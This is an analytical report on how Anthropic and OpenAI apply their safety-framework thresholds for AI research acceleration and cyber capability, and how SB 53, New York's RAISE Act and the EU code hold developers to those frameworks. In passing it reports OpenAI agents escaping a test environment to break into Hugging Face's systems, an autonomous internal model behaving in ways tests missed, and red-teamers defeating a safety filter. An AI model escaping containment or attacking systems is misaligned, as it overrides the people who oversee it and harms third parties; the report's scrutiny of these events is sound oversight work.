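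If the new model had scored one point more, the rate would have been about 33 points a year, well over the threshold. If no model sets another record for the next three months, the same five points will be spread over 159 days, and the rate will be about 11 a year, below the old trend. Because records come in jumps, a rate measured from one record to the next can vary widely. The baseline is also debatable, because Anthropic's definition calls for one without significant help from AI, and AI may already have been helping researchers during the years used for the old trend. Version 3.4 requires at least three model generations for the fastest past rate but sets no minimum for the new rate that Anthropic compares with it.

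### How Anthropic has judged the threshold

Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, rated the risk from automated research "very low". In the tests behind this rating, Opus 4.6 reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set of AI research tasks, and scored 0.613 on another set. If it had scored below 0.6 on the second set, Anthropic would have ruled out that it was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. That threshold was based on the judgement of the person who designed the tests. Anthropic could therefore no longer use the tests to show that the model lacked an entry-level researcher's ability.

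Anthropic therefore relied heavily on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether there was a more than 50 percent chance that better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. None thought there was. They said that the model could not manage its own work on ambiguous, week-long tasks and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by between 30 and 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent, or a doubling.

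The survey's logic is sound, because a model that can't replace one junior researcher can't replace the whole department. But the sample was small, and the respondents were Anthropic employees assessing their own company's claim. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section at Anthropic's invitation. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report does not adequately support its finding of very low risk, but does not claim that the risk was high. METR (2026) later updated its review and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

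By the summer, the question had shifted from replacement to acceleration. In its second report, the August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic again concluded that it had not met the threshold, though SiliconANGLE quotes it as "less confident in this assessment" than before. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low.

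METR calculated from the private version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

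Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, show the estimate rising in the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimate of at least 1.5 in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model. The estimate reached about 1.9 once METR's analysis included models that Anthropic had not released, so part of the increase came from a decision about which models to count.

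In early November METR published a deeper investigation, for which Anthropic supplied internal data and staff interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, the plausible range ran from about 1.3 to 3 times, so the threshold of 2 falls well within it. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from the findings that Anthropic had already passed the threshold.

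The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that the model had not met Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had determined the threshold was met, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

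The word "expect" in the definition allowed Anthropic to decide this way. Including it makes sense because faster progress appears in scores only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for proof may add safeguards too late. But a determination based on forecasts is harder to check than one based on results, and Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

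### Who decides and what follows

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on each Risk Report. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. A report needs the approval of the board and the trust only if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' systems would pose similar risks anyway. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report. The officer also settles disputes about what the policy means, and staff can report breaches of it anonymously.

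Once Anthropic crosses the threshold, it plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, and assess its models' behaviour systematically. It also plans to develop internal attacks on its safeguards that find more weaknesses than outside participants in its bug bounty programme do. Some of this work came before the determination. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the bug bounty goal on 6 October.

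Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Earlier versions of its policy did contain such a promise, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.4 turns the most demanding safeguards, including security against well-resourced states, into recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic does promise to delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it has not matched their precautions.

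Anthropic may still choose to wait, and it says in version 3.4 that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations. Its chief executive wrote in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when they see signs of trouble. Outside the two promised cases, version 3.4 relies on Anthropic being willing to do so.

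The firmest consequence of crossing the threshold is external review. Anthropic must have at least one outside organisation review a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that readers need to assess the risk. Under the policy, a model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. In November, Anthropic concluded that its pace of progress had crossed the threshold, but it did not name a model. Read literally, the policy might still not require a review, although Anthropic has been commissioning them.

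The value of a review depends on what the reviewers can see and publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access for the November investigation, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason, but it also means the public will see less of the evidence as AI research accelerates.

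### Why Anthropic loosened the policy, and what critics say

One of the reasons Anthropic (2026) gave when it published version 3.0 was a "zone of ambiguity" in which a model has clearly come close to a threshold but nobody can show whether it has crossed it. In Anthropic's example, its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

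Anthropic also argued that it could not meet the highest safety levels alone. A study by the research organisation RAND found that the strongest level of security for AI models was "currently not possible" and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped governments would intervene as models crossed the thresholds, but they were slow to act. It reasoned that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace of AI development. It could have technically kept its promises by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would defeat their purpose.

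These reasons don't all support the same changes. Tests go out of date quickly, which is a good reason not to set them years ahead. The limits of what one company can achieve alone may justify dropping a promise to halt. But ambiguity about whether a model has crossed a threshold is a poor reason to ask less of its developer, because a cautious company can act as though it has. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it added safeguards against biological weapons without being certain that its model needed them.

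Critics object most to Anthropic's control over both the wording of the threshold and the decision about whether it has been met. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that in the August report Anthropic concedes several of his objections but leaves its conclusions unchanged. He sums up its approach to the thresholds as "The Rules Are Serious But Not Literal". The revisions partly support this criticism. Anthropic replaced the entry-level test when its models were getting close to it, and it narrowed the acceleration test in July, when by its own figures the speed-up was close to a factor of two. But four months later Anthropic declared the threshold met, before any of its current models had qualified, which it would be unlikely to do if it were rewording the threshold to avoid it.

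GovAI's assessment is more favourable. It values the Risk Reports and the published safety goals because they make Anthropic more transparent, though both depend largely on what the company reports about itself. It worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. This is a reasonable defence of dropping the promise to halt, which Anthropic says it could not have kept on its own, but it does less to justify the November determination, because Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind it.

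## OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" cybersecurity levels

OpenAI's safety framework has two capability thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. In 2026, outsiders twice questioned whether the company had done what it promised when a model appeared to reach one of them. Both disputes were about how to interpret a few words in a table.

### The two definitions

OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers only "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets separate thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, so a model can be High in one area and below High in another.

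| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, including by running whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" automatically, or by automatically finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment; contributions to better cyberdefence |
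| Critical | With tools but "without human intervention", find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical, real-world systems; or devise and carry out "novel strategies" for whole attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

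A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about and so haven't fixed. A "hardened" target is one that its owners have set up to resist attack. The framework does not define how much resistance makes a target "hardened", or how much less makes it "reasonably" hardened. Because the High definition uses the word "including", a model could also qualify in some way OpenAI did not list.

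OpenAI intends the two levels to differ in kind. High capabilities increase existing risks, while Critical ones create a new sort of threat "with no ready precedent". In December 2025 OpenAI explained that High meant models that can build working zero-day exploits for attacking well-defended systems remotely, or give substantial help with complex, stealthy intrusions. But a model that can build such exploits is already close to Critical. The levels then differ in how many systems the model can attack, how serious the flaws are and how much human help it needs. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, had already complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the High threshold "sounds pretty vague" and the Critical one extremely high. He also pointed out that AI might help human hackers enormously before it automated their work.

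Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is a standard rather than a rule. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model released that February, shows how much judgement this takes. Testers spent 1,375 hours trying to get past one of the model's filters and found six methods that worked on every example they had. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about 10 hours. OpenAI still judged the risk sufficiently minimised, partly because it could detect and ban users who got through. That judgement may have been right, but outsiders have no number to check it against.

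OpenAI also decides when a model has reached a level. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body appointed by the company's leadership, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but the decision also rests on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

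In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, but it did not do so. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later OpenAI applied the old definition to its newest model, and the April 2025 version still appears to be current in December 2026. A separate document for regulators, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, repeats both definitions almost word for word as "Tier 2" and "Tier 3", but neither its tiers nor its rules on safety mitigations include the promise to halt development.

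### "Treated as" High

OpenAI had expected its models to reach the High threshold. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's models' scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach the High threshold.

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold, but could not rule it out.

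OpenAI started from past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It chose a test for each skill and set a pass mark, which it calls a "canary threshold". A model that fails any of the tests is not High, but one that passes them all only might be. For example, the simulated networks used to test whole attacks lacked the defences and monitoring of a hardened target.

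GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. It succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On CVE-Bench, which tests how consistently a model can attack real flaws in web applications, it scored 90 percent, compared with 87 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had kept the older model below High because it was not consistent enough. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so if that score decided the classification, the difference was about three attempts out of 102. There was also evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was not High, because it solved none of a different set of multi-stage attack scenarios run by Irregular, a security company.

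"Treated as High" describes this evidence accurately. The phrase commits OpenAI to safeguards but not to a claim about what the model can do. If someone proved that GPT-5.3-Codex could not automate a serious attack, that would not make OpenAI's statement false. This is a sensible safety policy, as it was when Anthropic did the same for biological weapons, because needless safeguards usually do less harm than missing ones.

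But outsiders learn little about a model from a precautionary label. A developer could treat every new model as High for years without ever saying whether any of them reached that level. People also easily leave out that the label is precautionary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), which took this to mean that OpenAI believed the model could meaningfully enable real-world harm. Altman stated as fact that the model had reached the High capability level, but OpenAI's system card does not support that claim.

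### "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy

By treating the model as High, OpenAI accepted the safeguards that go with that level. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work, were missing (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The allegation mattered legally because California now requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

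OpenAI had answered this in a note in the system card. It said it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that every model with High cyber capability needed these safeguards when used internally. It wrote that it had meant they were necessary only when High capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to realise a High-level threat such as a cyberattack.

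The framework's table lists the risk at each level in one column and the safeguards in another. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the risk column, where OpenAI warns that a model able to bypass OpenAI's internal controls could, in conjunction with long-range autonomy, compromise the company's ability to deal with all other risks. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment and does not mention autonomy.

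OpenAI has a reasonable case for its reading. The safeguard is clearly a response to that risk, and a model that can't act alone for long poses much less of it. Cybersecurity is the only category where High capability brings a misalignment requirement, and the only one where the risk column mentions autonomy. In a separate table, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as its response to long-range autonomy in models that are High in any category. This could mean that both conditions have to hold.

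The text still favours the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI wrote other conditions into the safeguards column, such as "for large-scale internal deployment", but not this one. An appendix to the framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" as one of five claims OpenAI can use to show that the risk from a misaligned model is low enough, and names tests of long-range autonomy as the evidence. So a lack of autonomy is one way to meet the requirement, and OpenAI would have to demonstrate it. OpenAI instead reads the requirement as not applying until there is evidence that the model has such autonomy.

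OpenAI could not have demonstrated it. The company conceded in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also said that its monitoring of internal use, which checked activity only afterwards, would not have been adequate for a formal report on the safeguards. A spokesperson told Nolan that the substitute tests had shown no long-range autonomy and that internal experts had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Evidence in the system card also supports the Midas Project's view. US government testers saw GPT-5.3-Codex still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

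OpenAI also applied two standards of proof. It treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model could automate whole cyber operations, but on long-range autonomy it relied on having no evidence that the model had the ability. Automating cyber operations without human direction is most of what the framework means by long-range autonomy, although the definition also includes deceiving people where an attack requires it. If OpenAI had been equally cautious on both questions, it would have treated the model as autonomous too, and the safeguards would have been required on either reading.

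Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same conclusion, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which is based on the Midas Project's own tracking.

OpenAI's position is weak even if the wording was ambiguous. The company wrote the sentence, disclosed the problem in the same document that announced the release, and chose the reading that required less of it. A promise does not bind a company that can later settle its ambiguities in its own favour. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. A dated amendment would at least have let people object before the release. Microsoft could have gone to court over the meaning of "AGI", but, as Gallagher points out, no independent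 body settles disputes over a safety framework before a model ships.

### Whether the July models were Critical

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and treated as High, and on a more capable unreleased model.

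*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already passed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several experts thought these models had reached Critical, which would have obliged OpenAI to halt development. Calvin said that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought that on "a plain reading" of the definition it did, but acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute, which is true of several phrases.

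| Words in the Critical definition | What someone would have to settle |
|---|---|
| "of all severity levels" | Does the model need an exploit at every level, or is a very serious one enough? |
| "many" systems | Are two enough? Are ten? |
| "critical systems" | Does a company that hosts AI models count, or only something like a power grid? |
| "without human intervention" | Is it intervention if people designed the test and started the agents? |
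| "novel strategies" | New to the world, or only worked out by the model itself? |
| "given only a high level desired goal" | Does an attack count if the model chose it as a shortcut in another task? |

Johnston said the exploits used in the break-in may not have been severe enough, and that the threshold might require one that gives an attacker deep control over a computer's operating system.

That doubt affects only half of the definition. A model can also be Critical by devising and carrying out a novel attack, from start to finish, on a hardened target. This half doesn't mention severity or the number of systems, so one successful attack could satisfy it. It provides the stronger argument that the models were Critical, because the agents attacked a real company, reportedly over several days, without anybody directing them. OpenAI could still have replied that the target was not hardened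 or that the strategy was not novel, and the framework has no test for either.

The framework calls for tests on versions of a model that almost never refuse a request, because the threshold concerns what the model is able to do. Pointing out that the test was run without safeguards would therefore not have been a good reply. OpenAI later said that its production safeguards would probably have prevented the incident, but that claim concerns the product on sale.

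The break-in also weakened OpenAI's argument from February. Johnston asked where the safeguards against misalignment were for models that clearly had long-range autonomy, if the safeguards depend on it. On 20 July OpenAI had described an internal model designed to work autonomously for very long periods. The model had behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests missed, and OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and strengthened its safeguards before restoring access. So OpenAI was taking precautions against misalignment, but its account doesn't show whether they met the framework's High standard.

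OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the July models were Critical, but promised a technical report on the incident. On 7 August, it answered indirectly in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), writing that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High "rather than Critical". It did not discuss the unreleased model separately or explain which part of the definition the models did not meet.

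### Astra and the promise to halt

The same post also discussed Astra, a newer model that was not involved in the break-in. After several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. In February, when OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High, it treated the model as though it had. Treating Astra as Critical in the same way would have meant halting its development until a Critical standard existed.

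OpenAI paused the activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let others continue. Separately, after the July incident, it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. It did not restart its largest planned training run until 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was Critical, the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release.

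The framework's wording gives OpenAI a defence, because the halt lasts only until the company has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI could say that its new requirements were that standard. Some of these requirements are quite exact. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

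These are substantial measures, and a company looking only for a loophole probably would not have accepted the delay. But the published framework contains no Critical standard to compare them with. Much weaker measures could have passed in the same way, because OpenAI wrote the standard, judged that it had met it and resumed the work, all before formally announcing that the threshold had been crossed.

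The September announcement is more useful as a guide to what "Critical" means. OpenAI restated the full definition, but its summary of what Astra can do is looser. The summary refers to flaws in "many well-protected systems" without mentioning severity, and replaces "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step". The evidence was benchmark results, two previously unknown flaws that Astra found and used during one of those tests, and expert-led assessments on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra gained the highest level of control in the operating system. OpenAI did not say which half of the definition this satisfied.

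If the finding rests on the half about exploits, OpenAI evidently does not require a model to demonstrate exploits at every level of severity or in many systems. The July models' exploits could then still differ from Astra's in severity, which was Johnston's point, but it would be harder to excuse those models on the grounds that they had attacked too few systems.

"Astra meets the Critical threshold" is a factual claim with published evidence behind it, unlike "we are treating this model as High". It also sets a precedent. If OpenAI's next model gets similar results and the company calls it High, outsiders can ask what has changed.

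## Laws that hold developers to their own published frameworks

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex had a legal side only because California's SB 53 had come into force five weeks before the model's release. SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, and the EU's AI Act achieves much the same through a code of practice. None of the three laws sets capability thresholds, so developers write their own. Public authorities can penalise developers that don't keep their own commitments.

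### California's SB 53

Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls SB 53 the first US law to regulate developers of frontier models. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

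A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including defining thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards, using outside assessors, and managing the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and their results.

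SB 53 covers only "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

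Developers may not make "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their framework. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an executive who sincerely believes a claim but never checked it might not be protected.

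SB 53's exception for honest mistakes covers a developer's statements, but not its failure to follow its own framework, which is a separate violation. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test a model every month, and announces that it has done so after its staff sign off on the records. If the records are wrong and one test never took place, the announcement may be excused, but the missing test is still a violation.

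Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, which depend on the severity of the violation and are capped at $1 million per violation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. For example, in the dispute over "in conjunction with", a court that accepted OpenAI's reading would find no breach, while one that accepted the Midas Project's reading would have to decide whether months without a safeguard were one violation or many.

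While SB 53 was before California's legislature, OpenAI (2025) urged the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. The final law lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal standard only in place of the state's rules for reporting incidents, and a developer still needs a framework that satisfies SB 53.

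### New York and the European Union

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than California's law. It would have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a standard no company had written for itself, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban, cut the penalties and adopted most of California's wording.

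The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The duty to have a framework comes from the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can use the code to demonstrate that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

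| | California | New York, as amended | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | The framework and a report on each new model, with redactions | The same | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Must the company follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the code |
| False statements | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance | The same | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given to the Commission on request |
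| Good faith | Excuses a statement that was also reasonable | The same | No general exception; negligence is enough for a fine |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general, with an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission, through its AI Office |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

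The code is not a law, so a company that breaks its framework does not automatically face a fine. But it loses its easiest way of showing compliance, and the Commission can then investigate whether it has broken the Act. The Commission said that during the code's first year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Its power to fine them began on 2 August 2026.

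For a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, the maximum penalty would be $600 million in the EU and $1 million in California. The California fine equals about 26 minutes of that company's revenue and will not deter anyone by itself, though a company might lose customers and staff if it were publicly found to have broken its safety promises.

### Why a vaguer framework is easier to obey

SB 53 exposes a developer to more legal risk if its framework makes precise promises. For example, one developer might promise not to release any model that scores above 60 percent on a named hacking test until an outside team has failed to break its safeguards in 100 hours of trying, while another promises to "consider appropriate safeguards" if a model's hacking ability becomes "severe". If both release the same model with the same weak safeguards, the attorney general can prove a breach by the first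 developer using two numbers, but the second can say that it considered the matter. The first developer's lawyers therefore have a reason to recommend the second's wording.

Stelling and colleagues measured how common such wording is. For SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, they graded the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria drawn from high-risk industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. They recorded a score, the quotations behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

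The model framework consists of pairs of if-then thresholds. A company first decides what probability and severity of harm it will accept. It then chooses a measurable sign of danger, such as a test score, and a measurable level of protection that must be in place once a model shows that sign. If the company can't reach that level of protection, it pauses.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if, for each criterion, it adopted the best practice found among the twelve companies.

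| Area | Median | Best practice of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The last column is the most useful result because it counters the objection that precise commitments are impractical. Each practice counted in the 54 percent had already been put in writing by at least one competitor. The combined score is lowest for analysing and evaluating risks, the area that includes thresholds. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for big decisions, including whether to pause development.

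These grades have limits. SaferAI scored the companies against a model that some of its own staff had helped write, and another group might weight the criteria differently. The scores reflect what companies had written down, so a careful company with a thin document would do badly. Several frameworks, including Anthropic's, have also changed since. But a low score for documentation matters more under SB 53, because the attorney general enforces what the documents say.

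In 2025, Google DeepMind removed the number from its framework's first threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Under the February version, a model reached the threshold if it could "significantly assist" with high-impact attacks and cut their overall cost by "an order of magnitude or more". Testers could at least try to measure a tenfold saving by timing teams of hackers with and without the model. Under the September version, a model reached the threshold if it gave "sufficient uplift" (extra help) with such attacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale". One argument for the change is that a model could make a minor kind of attack ten times cheaper without doing much damage, and the company wants to prevent harm. But an outsider would now have to establish how much help is sufficient, how much harm to expect from it, and what scale of harm counts as severe.

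A developer can also choose which promises go into the document it files under the law. Anthropic and OpenAI have separate documents for regulators, and OpenAI's leaves the company's promise to halt development out of its tiers and safeguard rules. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, so the attorney general could argue that OpenAI's older and stricter document also counts. OpenAI could answer that it has designated a different document as its framework.

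SB 53 puts some pressure on companies whose frameworks are vague. They have to justify material changes publicly, so a developer that removed a number from a threshold today would have to explain why. The law's ban on misleading statements also covers what a company tells journalists and customers, however loosely its framework is worded. The EU's code goes further and requires the risk tiers in a framework to be "measurable" and defined in terms of what models can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so there is always a threshold ahead of it. The company still chooses where the tiers lie, but the AI Office can object that a word like "severe" is not measurable.

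### When a safety report is due

Before these laws, developers and their critics also disagreed about when developers had to publish anything. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025, but did not publish a model card, which describes a model and its safety tests, until mid-April. Google said that the release was "experimental" and that it would publish a card when the model was generally available. But within days of the launch, anyone with a free account could use the model.

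Critics said Google had broken the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it and other companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixty British parliamentarians made the same accusation in an open letter in August 2025. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments.

The Seoul text doesn't clearly support either side. The companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to "provide public transparency" on how they carried out their commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. The text sets no deadline for publication and doesn't specify whether an experimental release counts as deployment. Critics could therefore argue that Google violated the intent of the promise, but they couldn't identify a specific date on which it broke the terms.

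| | Report on a new model | Change to the framework | Serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No deadline | No deadline | No duty to report |
| California, since January 2026 | Published before or at release | Published within 30 days | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, from January 2027 | Published before or at release | Published within 30 days | 72 hours |
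| EU code | To the AI Office by release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | To the AI Office within 5 business days | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Under California's rule, Google would have had to publish a report on 25 March. Its best defence would have been SB 53's definition of "deploy", which excludes giving outsiders a model "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. Google did say it wanted feedback from the experimental release, but it is hard to argue that evaluation was the main purpose of a product open to everybody. If that argument worked, any developer could postpone its report by calling a launch a test.

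Under the EU code, Google would have had to file an interim report without delay, and its 15 extra business days would have ended on 15 April, about when the card appeared. But that report would have gone to the AI Office, and the public might have waited longer.

A deadline doesn't govern how detailed a report must be. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro also lacked detail, as its low scores on the *STREAM* criteria showed. SB 53 requires "summaries" of assessments and results, which a company could provide in a few sentences.

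The 30 days that SB 53 allows for publishing changes to a framework create another loophole. As the law is worded, a company could weaken a threshold, release a model under the new version the next day, and publish the change and its reasons four weeks later. An attentive reader might notice sooner, because the report released with the model would have to describe the steps the company had taken under its framework. Requiring companies to publish changes before they take effect would close the loophole.

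### California's complaint against OpenAI

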